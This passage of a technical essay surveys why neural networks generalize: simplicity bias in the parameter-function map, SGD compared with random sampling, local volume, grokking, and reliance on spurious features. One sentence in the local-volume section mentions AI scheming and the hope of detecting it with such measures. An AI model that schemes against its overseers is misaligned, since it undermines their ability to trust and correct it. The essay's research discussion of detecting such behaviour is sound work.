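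None of these models is close to a full language model. The theorems mostly describe training that continues indefinitely after the model fits its data. A language model trained on most of its text only once stops long before that, so its weights may still depend on their initial values. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) finds that how quickly this dependence fades is determined by the number of updates, the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay. The order of the data can also matter, since Gronich and Vardi cite a 2025 result in which using Adam on a few examples at a time produces a different bias from using it on all of them at once.

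The broader claim that the optimizer affects which function a model learns does not depend on these limits. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial data, different optimizers selected different functions even when their test losses were statistically indistinguishable. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that researchers should choose optimizers partly for the solutions they favour, as they already do with architectures. To choose an optimizer that favours an intended feature over a proxy, however, they would need to know which of the two is stronger in the network's parametrization. In the pixel experiment, that depended on the brightness of a single pixel.

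## Whether networks favour simple functions, and where the preference comes from

A network's inductive bias may come mainly from how its weights map to functions, rather than from the optimizer. Drawing the weights at random, without any training, produces some functions much more often than others, because more settings of the weights compute them. If these common functions are simple, almost any method of finding weights that fit the data will tend to return a simple function.

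The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied this map in a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs allow 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 outputs, giving 2^128 (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network could express almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

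The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so about 1 per cent of the weight settings produced the most common one. If every function had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude if the same curve holds for functions too rare to appear in any sample.

The main measure of simplicity was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads the 128 answers in order. A string of zeros scores low and a random string scores high. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. More probable functions also tended to be simpler by other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, although the measures did not always agree.

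A general result about input-output maps helps to explain this:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability of the function f, K(f) approximates its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The reasoning is that anyone who has the map can list the functions by probability and give the most probable ones the shortest codes. A function with a probability of one in 1,000 needs a code of only about ten bits, so it has a short description provided that the map has one too. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the maps of neural networks do. The bound allows a simple function to be rare, and it does not prove that any particular network favours some functions over others; the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

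### A preference just strong enough

A network with random weights is more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one, but there are so few simple functions that most weight settings need not compute one. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. According to Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, the probability of each one falls roughly as 2^(−K), so the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. By contrast, a function chosen uniformly at random from all possible functions almost always has close to the maximum complexity.

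This balance is enough for learning. A simple true rule is certain to fit 64 training labels, while an unrelated function fits them with probability 2^(−64). After the data rule out the functions that don't fit, the true rule and functions close to it hold most of the remaining weight. With a slightly weaker preference, say 2^(−0.9K), the total weight at complexity K would grow as 2^(0.1K), or about a thousandfold for every extra 100 bits, and complex functions would hold most of it.

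Mingard and colleagues tested this by changing the strength of the preference. In ReLU networks, the scale of the starting weights hardly affects the preference, but in networks with tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, larger starting weights weaken it. They again used seven on-off inputs, with ten layers of 40 tanh units, and drew the starting weights with a standard deviation σ between 1 and 8. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was too little to offset the greater number of complex functions.

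They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes on them, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks that started at σ = 1 did much better than those that started at σ = 8. The σ = 1 networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks learned functions more complex than it. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that chose uniformly at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

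In a further test relevant to the classical advice to limit capacity, Mingard and colleagues discarded every result above a complexity limit and gradually raised that limit. As it rose past the complexity of the target, the error on new inputs rose steadily for the learner with no preference but hardly changed for the σ = 1 networks, because they rarely learned complex functions even when the limit allowed them.

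Changing σ also changes how training proceeds, so these comparisons alone cannot show that the random network's preference is responsible. But Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be, using only the random samples and the data, and the predictions matched closely. They found similar patterns in fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, where a larger σ gave worse results, though they could not calculate the full prediction for these larger systems.

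### Random guessing against gradient descent

If the preference for simple functions comes mostly from the parameter-function map, training should find roughly the same functions as random sampling would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units that classified digits as odd or even. They trained it a million times from different random weights on the same 10,000 images, and identified the function each run found by its answers on 100 test images. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers.

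Drawing random weights until they fit 10,000 images is impractical, so Mingard and colleagues calculated the probabilities with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that a random network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability for both stochastic gradient descent and the random sampler. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for stochastic gradient descent and 1.61 per cent for the sampler. Adam and related optimizers gave similar results, as did convolutional networks and a recurrent network trained on film reviews. The choice of optimizer made small differences, which Mingard and colleagues call second-order effects. Like any held-out test, this comparison doesn't show whether a network relies on the digit or on a spurious feature that always appears with it.

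In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) avoided the infinite-width approximation by drawing a network's weights at random until it classified every training example correctly. They concluded that good generalization does not depend strongly on the choice of optimizer. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) had reached a similar view in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, after training an image network with 11 gradient-based methods and two gradient-free ones. With every method, the network generalized far better than a linear model.

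The guessing experiment is feasible only for tiny tasks, because a function picked at random fits 16 yes-or-no labels once in 65,536 tries, and each extra example doubles the number of tries. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated it with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and a small convolutional network. With starting weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, networks trained by gradient descent classified 83.6 per cent of new images correctly, and guessed networks 82.8 per cent. With a standard, smaller starting scale, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent, while the guessed networks did no better than before.

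Large starting weights make a ReLU network very confident. Once it classifies the training images correctly, its loss is already low, so the gradients almost vanish and training stops early, with the boundary still close to some of the images. The larger weights don't affect guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number does not change which class the network picks. Guessing therefore appeared to equal gradient descent because the large starting weights had made gradient descent perform worse. Still, 82.8 per cent is well above the 50 per cent expected from chance, which shows that the architecture alone provides a useful preference.

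Peleg and Hein then varied the network's size. Widening it improved the networks that gradient descent found, which had larger margins, but made little difference to the guessed ones. Adding layers made both kinds worse. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer and the harm from depth to the architecture. Most double-descent experiments vary width, so this result is evidence against the idea that wider networks generalize better because a greater share of their weight settings compute good functions. However, the training sets were very small.

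A theoretical result matches the finding above on width but not on depth. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in matrix factorization, the model behind the table-completion example, guessed solutions generalize worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. The effect of depth therefore seems to vary with the task and the kind of network.

These results are hard to reconcile with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found. Peleg and Hein object that an infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks. But the guessed networks in their experiments hardly changed with width, so the size of the training set may matter more. Peleg and Hein used 16 images, while Mingard and colleagues used 10,000. With 10,000 images, the optimizer has far less influence over which function the network learns. No one can check this by guessing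 networks, because finding one that fits that many images would take too many tries.

### How long a network remembers its starting weights

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* reports a more practical test, which used ResNets and the full CIFAR-10 task to measure how much a trained network's accuracy still depends on the scale of its starting weights. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a low learning rate and 128 images per step, a nine-layer network fit more than 99.5 per cent of the training images at every scale, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data left the gap almost unchanged.

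With Adam, AdamW or Muon, the gap was between 4 and 5 points. It disappeared with a standard recipe for stochastic gradient descent, which combined a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and training on altered copies of the images. This recipe also gave the best accuracy in the study, 94.2 per cent.

A model with two weights shows why long training may not remove the influence of the starting weights. Let the output be abx, where a and b are the weights. The gradient is gb with respect to a and ga with respect to b, where g is the same factor in both. With very small steps, a² and b² therefore change at the same rate, so a² − b² keeps its starting value however long training lasts. Weight decay shrinks this difference exponentially. Large steps, small batches and Adam's rescaling also change it.

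*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* concludes that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularization during training and not from the random network. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the experiments show only that good training removes the effect of the starting weights' overall scale. The architecture still determines which weight settings compute which functions, and weight decay may simply move the network into a region where simple functions are common. The study does undermine the assumption that we can infer a trained network's preferences from how it behaved before training.

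### Poisoned networks and local volume

Networks that fit the training data yet predict badly on new data are useful for testing these ideas, but ordinary training on real labels rarely produces them. Huang and colleagues made such "poisoned" networks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images while the network learned the training images. If good solutions are common and bad ones rare, a poisoned network should lie in a much smaller region of weight space than one that generalises well.

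Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured this using local volume, the probability that weights drawn at random from the initial distribution fall within a certain region around the trained weights. The region contains all the weights that can be reached in a straight line from the trained ones without the network's behaviour changing by more than a small amount, usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities).

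To estimate it, they pick random directions and search along each for the distance r at which the behaviour changes too much. For ordinary volume in N dimensions, the formula is

volume = (A/N) × average of r^N over all directions

where A is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in N dimensions. They use a version of this that weights each point by its probability under the starting distribution. Otherwise some regions would be infinite, for example when a weight is attached to a pixel that is always blank.

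The average is hard to estimate because r is raised to the power N. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction in which r is only 1 per cent longer contributes about 10^14,700 times as much to the average. A few rare directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a sample of a hundred or a thousand will almost certainly miss them. The simple estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling the flatter directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. They identify these directions from records that the Adam optimiser already keeps. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so they can treat a larger estimate as a better one. They still do not know how close the best estimates are to the true volume.

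For ConvNeXt, an image network with 3.4 million weights, the poisoned version had a smaller local volume than the normal one, as predicted. The difference could be detected without the images used to poison it. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, because the extra term slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its loss on the poisoning images also diverged sharply from its loss on other new images.

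The negative logarithm of the local volume is a description length, in a code defined by the starting distribution. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a local volume of one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, whereas storing each weight at standard precision takes 32. Either the estimated volume is far too low or the starting distribution is a poor code for trained weights. So the estimates are better for comparing similar networks than as absolute measures of simplicity, and the single comparison of a normal with a poisoned ConvNeXt is weak evidence for the general claim. Scherlis and Belrose hope such estimates will one day help detect scheming, and local volume also comes up in the dispute over how likely scheming is.

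### What singular learning theory adds

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how a Bayesian chooses between regions of weight space as the data grow. Take a small region around a good solution, and let L be the average loss of that solution on n examples. According to Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, the region's free energy is approximately

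F = nL + λ log n

and its posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F). The Bayesian therefore prefers the region with the lowest free energy. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures how quickly the good settings run out as one demands a better fit. If V(c) is the volume of the settings whose expected loss is within c of the best, then V(c) shrinks roughly as c^λ when c gets small. With n examples, the Bayesian tolerates a shortfall of about 1/n, so the surviving volume is about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

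λ is half the number of weights when the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum, and lower when some changes to the weights make little or no difference to the loss. For example, if the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is within c of the minimum form a disc of area πc, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √c, so λ is 1/2.

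Suppose that a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher per example than a complex one, but a λ that is lower by 50. The Bayesian prefers the simple solution, even though it is less accurate, until 0.001n exceeds 50 log n, at about 670,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that this trade-off could favour a simple solution that the designers did not intend, even when the data specify the intended one correctly.

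If the two solutions fit equally well, more data strengthens the preference for the one with the lower λ, since the odds in its favour grow as n raised to the difference in λ. In the earlier case of two rules with fixed prior probabilities, the odds between tied rules stayed the same because each rule was a single hypothesis that either fit or did not. Each solution here is a region of weights, some of which fit better than others. As the data accumulate, the part of the region that still fits well shrinks more slowly for the solution with the lower λ.

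This theory describes Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may not find the same weights. They cite studies in which λ was a useful guide to how internal structure develops in small networks. But λ only measures how fast volume shrinks, so two regions with the same λ can have very different volumes. Scherlis and Belrose found that local volume in their networks shrank at the rate expected when every direction matters, with no sign of the lower values that make the theory interesting. They suspect this is because they measured changes in behaviour instead of loss, or because they used the starting distribution.

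### Grokking

In grokking, a network moves from memorizing to a general solution so late in training that the change is easy to see. Power and colleagues named it in 2022. They trained a small transformer on tasks such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96. It soon learned the training equations but stayed close to chance on the rest. Much later in training, it learned to solve those too.

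The general method takes fewer bits to describe than a table of memorized answers. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such equations, and a table of half of the answers takes about 31,000 bits. The table grows with each further equation, while a method for dividing stays the same size. Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking in a similar way, but compared the size of the weights instead of the number of bits. On their account, the network quickly learns a circuit that memorizes and slowly learns one that generalizes, and the general circuit needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Weight decay then shifts the network from the memorizing circuit to the general one. With too few training examples, the memorizing circuit needs smaller weights, so this shift doesn't happen.

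Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed that grokking and double descent are the same phenomenon. In their model, a network learns three kinds of pattern at different speeds. Heuristics come early and generalize well, memorized patterns come next and generalize badly, and the slowest patterns generalize well and eventually take over. Pattern i classifies a training example correctly at time t with probability

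pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

where γᵢ is the highest probability it reaches, αᵢ is its speed and bᵢ is the time of its fastest growth. When the heuristics work fairly well, test accuracy rises, falls and rises again, as in double descent. When they are nearly useless and the slow patterns are perfect, it stays low for a long time and then jumps, as in grokking.

Two observations support the proposal. First, the division task shows a small double descent. This happens because the network learns early that zero divided by anything is zero, then memorizes the training equations, and for a while does worse than chance on the other new equations. Second, Davies and colleagues reasoned that if grokking and double descent are the same phenomenon, grokking should occur as networks get larger, not only as they train for longer. They trained transformers of different widths on the division task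 and found that, as width increased, test loss fell, rose sharply near the point where the networks could fit the training equations, and fell again.

But the model is built on the assumption that training ends up favouring the patterns that generalize, which is what needs explaining. Varma and colleagues later gave a reason, at least for small arithmetic tasks with weight decay. Their explanation is harder to extend to the image experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, in which the second descent over training time appeared only when some labels were wrong. Unlike a network that groks, a network that has to keep fitting wrong labels can't stop memorizing. Grokking therefore doesn't settle Rohin Shah's doubt about that second descent.

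### Measures of simplicity in larger networks

Researchers can count functions only in toy networks, so work on larger ones relies on indirect measures. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) examined CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with captions. They smoothed the models' responses step by step, which should strengthen a preference for simple functions. An established measure, based on how much the output varies along a path between two images, showed no consistent trend. In one model it stayed between 0.31 and 0.32.

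They then divided the models' sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image by their sensitivity to fine detail. In the same model, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as the responses became smoother. After further training, models with a higher ratio generally did better on images from a different source but were easier to fool with small changes designed to mislead them. The ratio is a sensible measure of smoothness for images, but it is weak evidence of whether the model's function has a short description.

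| Measure | What counts as simple | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | regular patterns in the full list of answers | networks with seven on-off inputs and about 2,000 to 15,000 weights |
| Critical sample ratio | few inputs lie close to a change of class | small image networks, up to about 2 million weights |
| Local volume | many nearby weight settings behave alike | a poisoned and a normal network of 3.4 million weights |
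| λ | good settings run out slowly as the required fit tightens | Bayesian theory, and studies of small networks |
| Coarse-to-fine sensitivity | the output depends little on fine detail | CLIP models |

The critical sample ratio links the toy experiments to the image networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a four-layer network, recorded its answers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and found that the ratio was closely related to a function's probability. In the odd-and-even task, Mingard and colleagues found that functions with a lower ratio were more probable and more accurate.

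The evidence that networks favour functions with short descriptions is therefore good for very small networks and indirect for image networks of a few million weights. None of these experiments establishes it for a large language model. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the preference for simplicity that random networks already have.

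## How a model can predict well on average and still rely on the wrong feature

A double-descent curve normally shows the average error on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose that a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not once conditions change, agrees with the label in 99 per cent of cases. If test error falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent beyond the interpolation threshold, the larger models may have learned the intended feature and make a few random mistakes, or they may have learned the spurious feature perfectly and be wrong whenever it disagrees with the label. The curve would look the same in both cases. If the spurious feature later disagreed with the label in half of cases, the error would stay near 1 per cent for models that had learned the intended feature and rise to 50 per cent for models that had learned the spurious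 one.

Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it does well on ordinary tests but fails when conditions change. To detect shortcuts, researchers group the test data by label and spurious feature, then report the worst-group error, which is the highest error in any group.

### Average error falls while worst-group error rises

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured both kinds of error as models grew. One task was to tell blond hair from other colours in CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces in which most blond people were women. The other used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds placed on land or water backgrounds, usually the matching one. During training, the researchers gave rare groups extra weight so that every group counted equally.

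On CelebA, widening a ten-layer network from width 1 to width 96 lowered average test error. But test error on the worst group, blond men, rose from 25.6 per cent for the smallest network to more than 60 per cent for networks that fit every training example. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier was trained on up to 10,000 random features. Its error on the worst group, waterbirds on land, was lowest with only 90 features, at 26.6 per cent, and was at least 42.4 per cent once the classifier fit the training data exactly.

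When Sagawa and colleagues trained without the extra weights, worst-group error was high at every model size. Smaller models therefore relied on the spurious feature too, and increasing model size made the extra weights, the usual remedy, ineffective.

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested training without extra weights more widely, on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and a language task. Larger models did not have higher worst-group error on any of these. Networks trained from scratch had about the same worst-group error at every size, but networks pretrained on other data improved with size on Waterbirds and the language task. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had about 18 per cent less worst-group error than an 18-layer one. The effect of size therefore depends on the training method and on what the model learned beforehand.

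Sagawa and colleagues also used 3,000 artificial examples to find which properties of the data matter. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90 per cent of them and was much less noisy than the intended feature. Worst-group error was 28.5 per cent for the best small model and about 55 per cent for very large ones. When they made the groups equal in size, or replaced the spurious feature with noise, the largest models had the lowest worst-group error.

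### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that a large model can keep the spurious rule and memorize the examples that contradict it. In the two-feature example of gradient descent, one exception was enough to force the intended rule, because a model with two weights had no other way to fit the exception. A model with more features can use the extra ones to memorize it.

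Suppose a training set has 100 inputs, and the correct response to each is 1. The intended feature is 1 in every input, while the proxy is 3 in 99 of them and −3 in the last. Each input also has a private feature, which has a squared size of 10 in that input and is zero in all the others. If the intended feature and the proxy leave an error of e on an input, a weight on that input's private feature can correct it, which adds e²/10 to the squared length of the weights.

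The intended rule (1, 0) fits every training example without memorizing and has a squared length of 1. The weights (0.1, 0.3) have a squared length of only 0.1 and fit the 99 majority examples, but they give −0.8 instead of 1 on the exception. Correcting that error by memorizing the exception adds 1.8²/10, for a total of about 0.42. The minimum-norm fit is a mixture, with weights of about (0.33, 0.22) and a total squared length of 0.33, half of which comes from memorizing the exception. It fits every training example, but a new input shares no private feature with the training data, so the model outputs 0.98 on new majority cases and −0.31 on new minority cases.

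The table shows how the result changes with the data.

| Change to the example | Intended weight | Proxy weight | Output on new majority cases | Output on new minority cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.98 | −0.31 |
| Private features of squared size 1 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Ten exceptions among the 100 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| One example of each kind | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
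| The exception must reach 5 instead of 1 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

When private features are smaller, the model needs a larger weight to correct the same error by memorizing. A model that keeps the proxy also has to memorize each exception separately, so it needs more of these weights when there are more exceptions.

In benign overfitting, the weak directions let a model fit wrong labels with little effect on new predictions. The private features similarly let the model fit a correct label that is evidence against the proxy, so it can still rely on the proxy for other inputs.

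Giving the exception extra weight in the loss would not change the outcome. The minimum-norm fit has no error on any example, so the weight would multiply an error of zero. Similarly, when a linear classifier can separate its training data, weighted and unweighted training lead to the same maximum-margin boundary.

Discarding majority examples does work, as the fourth row shows. Only the sign of a classifier's output matters, so an output of 0.17 on both kinds of input is enough. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA, keeping 3.4 per cent of the data so that all groups were the same size. A large network then had an average error of 11.1 per cent and a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent. The best small network, trained on all the data with extra weight on minority examples, had an average error of 11.3 per cent and a worst-group error of 25.6 per cent.

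They also proved that a linear classifier can fail in this way. If at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and the proxy is much less noisy than the intended feature, then with enough noise features the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of some group. In one case that meets these conditions, a reweighted classifier without any noise features misclassifies less than a quarter of every group.

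A penalty on large weights can prevent memorizing, and in these experiments a stronger penalty lowered the worst-group error of large models but raised their average error. Choosing the penalty by ordinary test error, however, does not reliably prevent a model from relying on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that, in ridge regression, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases this reliance. A slightly weaker penalty would reduce it but would raise the ordinary loss.

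### When every exact fit relies on the spurious feature

One might hope to find a better training method that still fits the data exactly. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that in some settings no such method exists. They consider linear classifiers and data from two environments, such as two hospitals. An input with label y, which is 1 or −1, is

x = y(c + θs) + noise

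where c is the direction of the intended signal and s is the direction of the spurious one, at right angles to it. The number θ says how the spurious signal relates to the label. It is 1 in the first environment and has some other fixed value in the second. The training method knows which environment each example came from. The robust error of a classifier is its error under the worst θ between −1 and 1.

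The theorem covers any two sample sizes above 65 and any required margin up to a certain limit. For any such choice, if θ in the second environment is not too negative, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of features for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99 per cent:

1. Some method that need not fit the data exactly finds a classifier with a robust error as low as one likes.
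2. A classifier that fits all the training data with the required margin exists, and is easy to find.
3. Every method that produces such a classifier has a robust error of at least one half.

The proof assumes that c and s point in random directions and that there are far more features than examples. All information about c and s then comes from the training data, so the useful part of any classifier is a combination of training inputs. To reach the margin, the classifier has to include enough inputs from the first environment, which also contain the spurious signal. Once the classifier's overlap with s is at least as large as its overlap with c, some value of θ makes the two cancel. In the settings of the theorem, the ideal classifier c also fits the training data, but no method can distinguish it from the other exact fits.

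The method that succeeds first trains a separate classifier for each environment on half of that environment's data, then uses the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers. The combination must give positive cases the same average score in both environments. If θ is 1 in one environment and −1/2 in the other, the two classifiers point roughly along c + s and c − s/2. Adding the first to twice the second gives 3c, which cancels the spurious part s. The second stage chooses only two weights, so it can't memorize the data.

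Wald and colleagues tested five published methods for removing spurious features, using 800 artificial examples from one environment and 100 from the other. The methods helped when there were few features, but as the number grew, the models fit the training data exactly and eventually did no better than with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalize how often the model missed waterbirds or land birds on the two backgrounds stopped working at about 1,000 features, where exact fits became possible. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the gap between backgrounds by about 20 per cent on average, regardless of the number of features.

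The theorem says that bad settings exist, and in all of them the spurious signal is stronger than the intended one. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, showed that an altered loss can repair the failure in other settings. For an example from group g, with label y and model output f(x), the loss is

ω log(1 + e^(−Δ y f(x) + ι))

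where ω, Δ and ι depend on the group. Ordinary reweighting changes only ω. The important number is Δ, which multiplies the output. A smaller Δ for the minority means that the model must give those examples a larger output to reach the same loss. In the memorizing example, this corresponds to requiring an output of 5 on the exception, which raises the output on new minority cases from −0.31 to 0.76.

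Behnia and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers with enough features, a properly tuned loss of this kind brings worst-group error towards zero as the model grows, provided that the two signals also grow at a suitable rate. The result holds however rare the minority is, and even with some wrong labels, but it requires the intended signal to be at least as strong as the spurious one. Using the loss also requires someone to have identified the spurious feature and recorded its value for every training example, whereas the two-stage method requires only a record of which environment each example came from.

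### Networks that ignore a better feature

A network can also rely on a shortcut for reasons other than memorization. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) studied tasks in which several features each predict the label perfectly. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using only that feature. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values form five bands that alternate between the classes needs four.

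In one experiment, networks trained on inputs with one simple feature and 49 banded ones relied entirely on the simple feature. Scrambling all the banded features had no effect on the networks' answers, but scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. The same happened with 249 banded features. Using every feature would have given a much wider margin, so the theorems on wide margins do not guarantee that a nonlinear network will use every predictive feature.

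Images gave the same result. Each training image had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had to classify cars and trucks from the photographs alone.

The preference can also reduce ordinary accuracy. In another test, the simple feature was right 95 per cent of the time, while each of several banded features was always right. Networks trained on the banded features alone reached 100 per cent on new cases. With the simple feature included, they fit between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the training examples but only about 95 per cent of new ones. Scrambling the simple feature reduced them to guessing, as before. They had apparently memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that covered them. Changing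 the learning rate, batch size or weight decay did not help.

These datasets isolate the effect by making one feature far simpler than the rest, but natural images rarely separate features so cleanly. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent used spurious features even when the intended rule was easy to learn. They identified two ways a spurious correlation can skew the training data enough to cause this.

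### When a longer rule is worth its length

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will give up a shortcut. They treat learning as an attempt to transmit the training labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule, and then supplies the information that the rule leaves out. Apart from a part that is the same for every rule, the expected cost for n examples is

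cost = length of the rule + n × excess bits per example

The excess is the average number of extra bits needed for each label because the rule predicts less well than the best possible rule.

Suppose that a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and loses 0.05 bits per example, while a robust rule takes 1,200 bits and loses nothing. The shortcut's total is 700 bits with 10,000 examples and 2,700 bits with 50,000, while the robust rule's total is always 1,200. The totals are equal at n = 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 examples, and the robust rule's total is shorter beyond that. If more varied data made the shortcut lose 0.5 bits per example, the totals would be equal at 2,000 examples. If the two rules make the same predictions on all the training data, the shortcut loses nothing and its total stays 1,000 bits shorter however many examples there are.

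More data can also work against the robust rule. Suppose that a third rule, 3,200 bits long, uses details of the training environments to save a further 0.01 bits per example. These savings offset its extra 2,000 bits of length over the robust rule after 2,000/0.01 = 200,000 examples. Between 20,000 and 200,000 examples, a learner that prefers short rules selects the robust one, because there are enough data to rule out the simple shortcut but too few to offset the complicated rule's extra length.

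Marty and colleagues tested both cases with small networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In the first case, the digit always determined the label, and its colour matched the label 75 per cent of the time. The networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on the digit's shape when they had more.

In the second case, the shape was right only 85 per cent of the time. Colour alone was useless because its meaning was reversed in half of the images, but a column of pixels at the edge of each image showed which meaning applied. Together, colour and the column always gave the right label. To use the column, a network had to memorize 100 different patterns. Networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the memorized patterns when they had more. Their ordinary accuracy improved with the switch, but the new rule would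 fail on images with unfamiliar patterns.

The researchers then varied how reliable and how complicated the features were. The amount of data at which networks switched features closely matched the theory's predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change because it includes only rules that use the features separately.

The success of these predictions depends on how the experiment measures length. Marty and colleagues trained networks on each feature alone and added up the extra errors the networks made before learning it. A short rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples, and it may not have a short description in any other language. The result is good evidence that which feature a network relies on depends on how quickly it learns each one separately. It is weaker evidence for a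 bias toward low Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody has run the same test on a large model, because measuring length this way requires training many networks from scratch.

Simplicity can help with natural images too, as in the CLIP experiments of Chang and colleagues.

### Accuracy on the line

Most of these experiments use data that researchers built to make two features conflict. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined a wider range of changes in the data and found a much more encouraging pattern. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on ordinary held-back data and on data from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, on scales stretched near 0 and 100 per cent, the points in many cases lay almost exactly on a straight line.

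In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Training data | Changed test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | a new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
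| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy usually dropped on the changed data, but models that did better on the ordinary test also did better on the changed data. On CIFAR-10, varying the model's size, regularization, optimizer, length of training or amount of data hardly ever altered the linear relationship between the two accuracies. For changes of this kind, an improvement beyond the interpolation threshold should therefore carry over to the new data.

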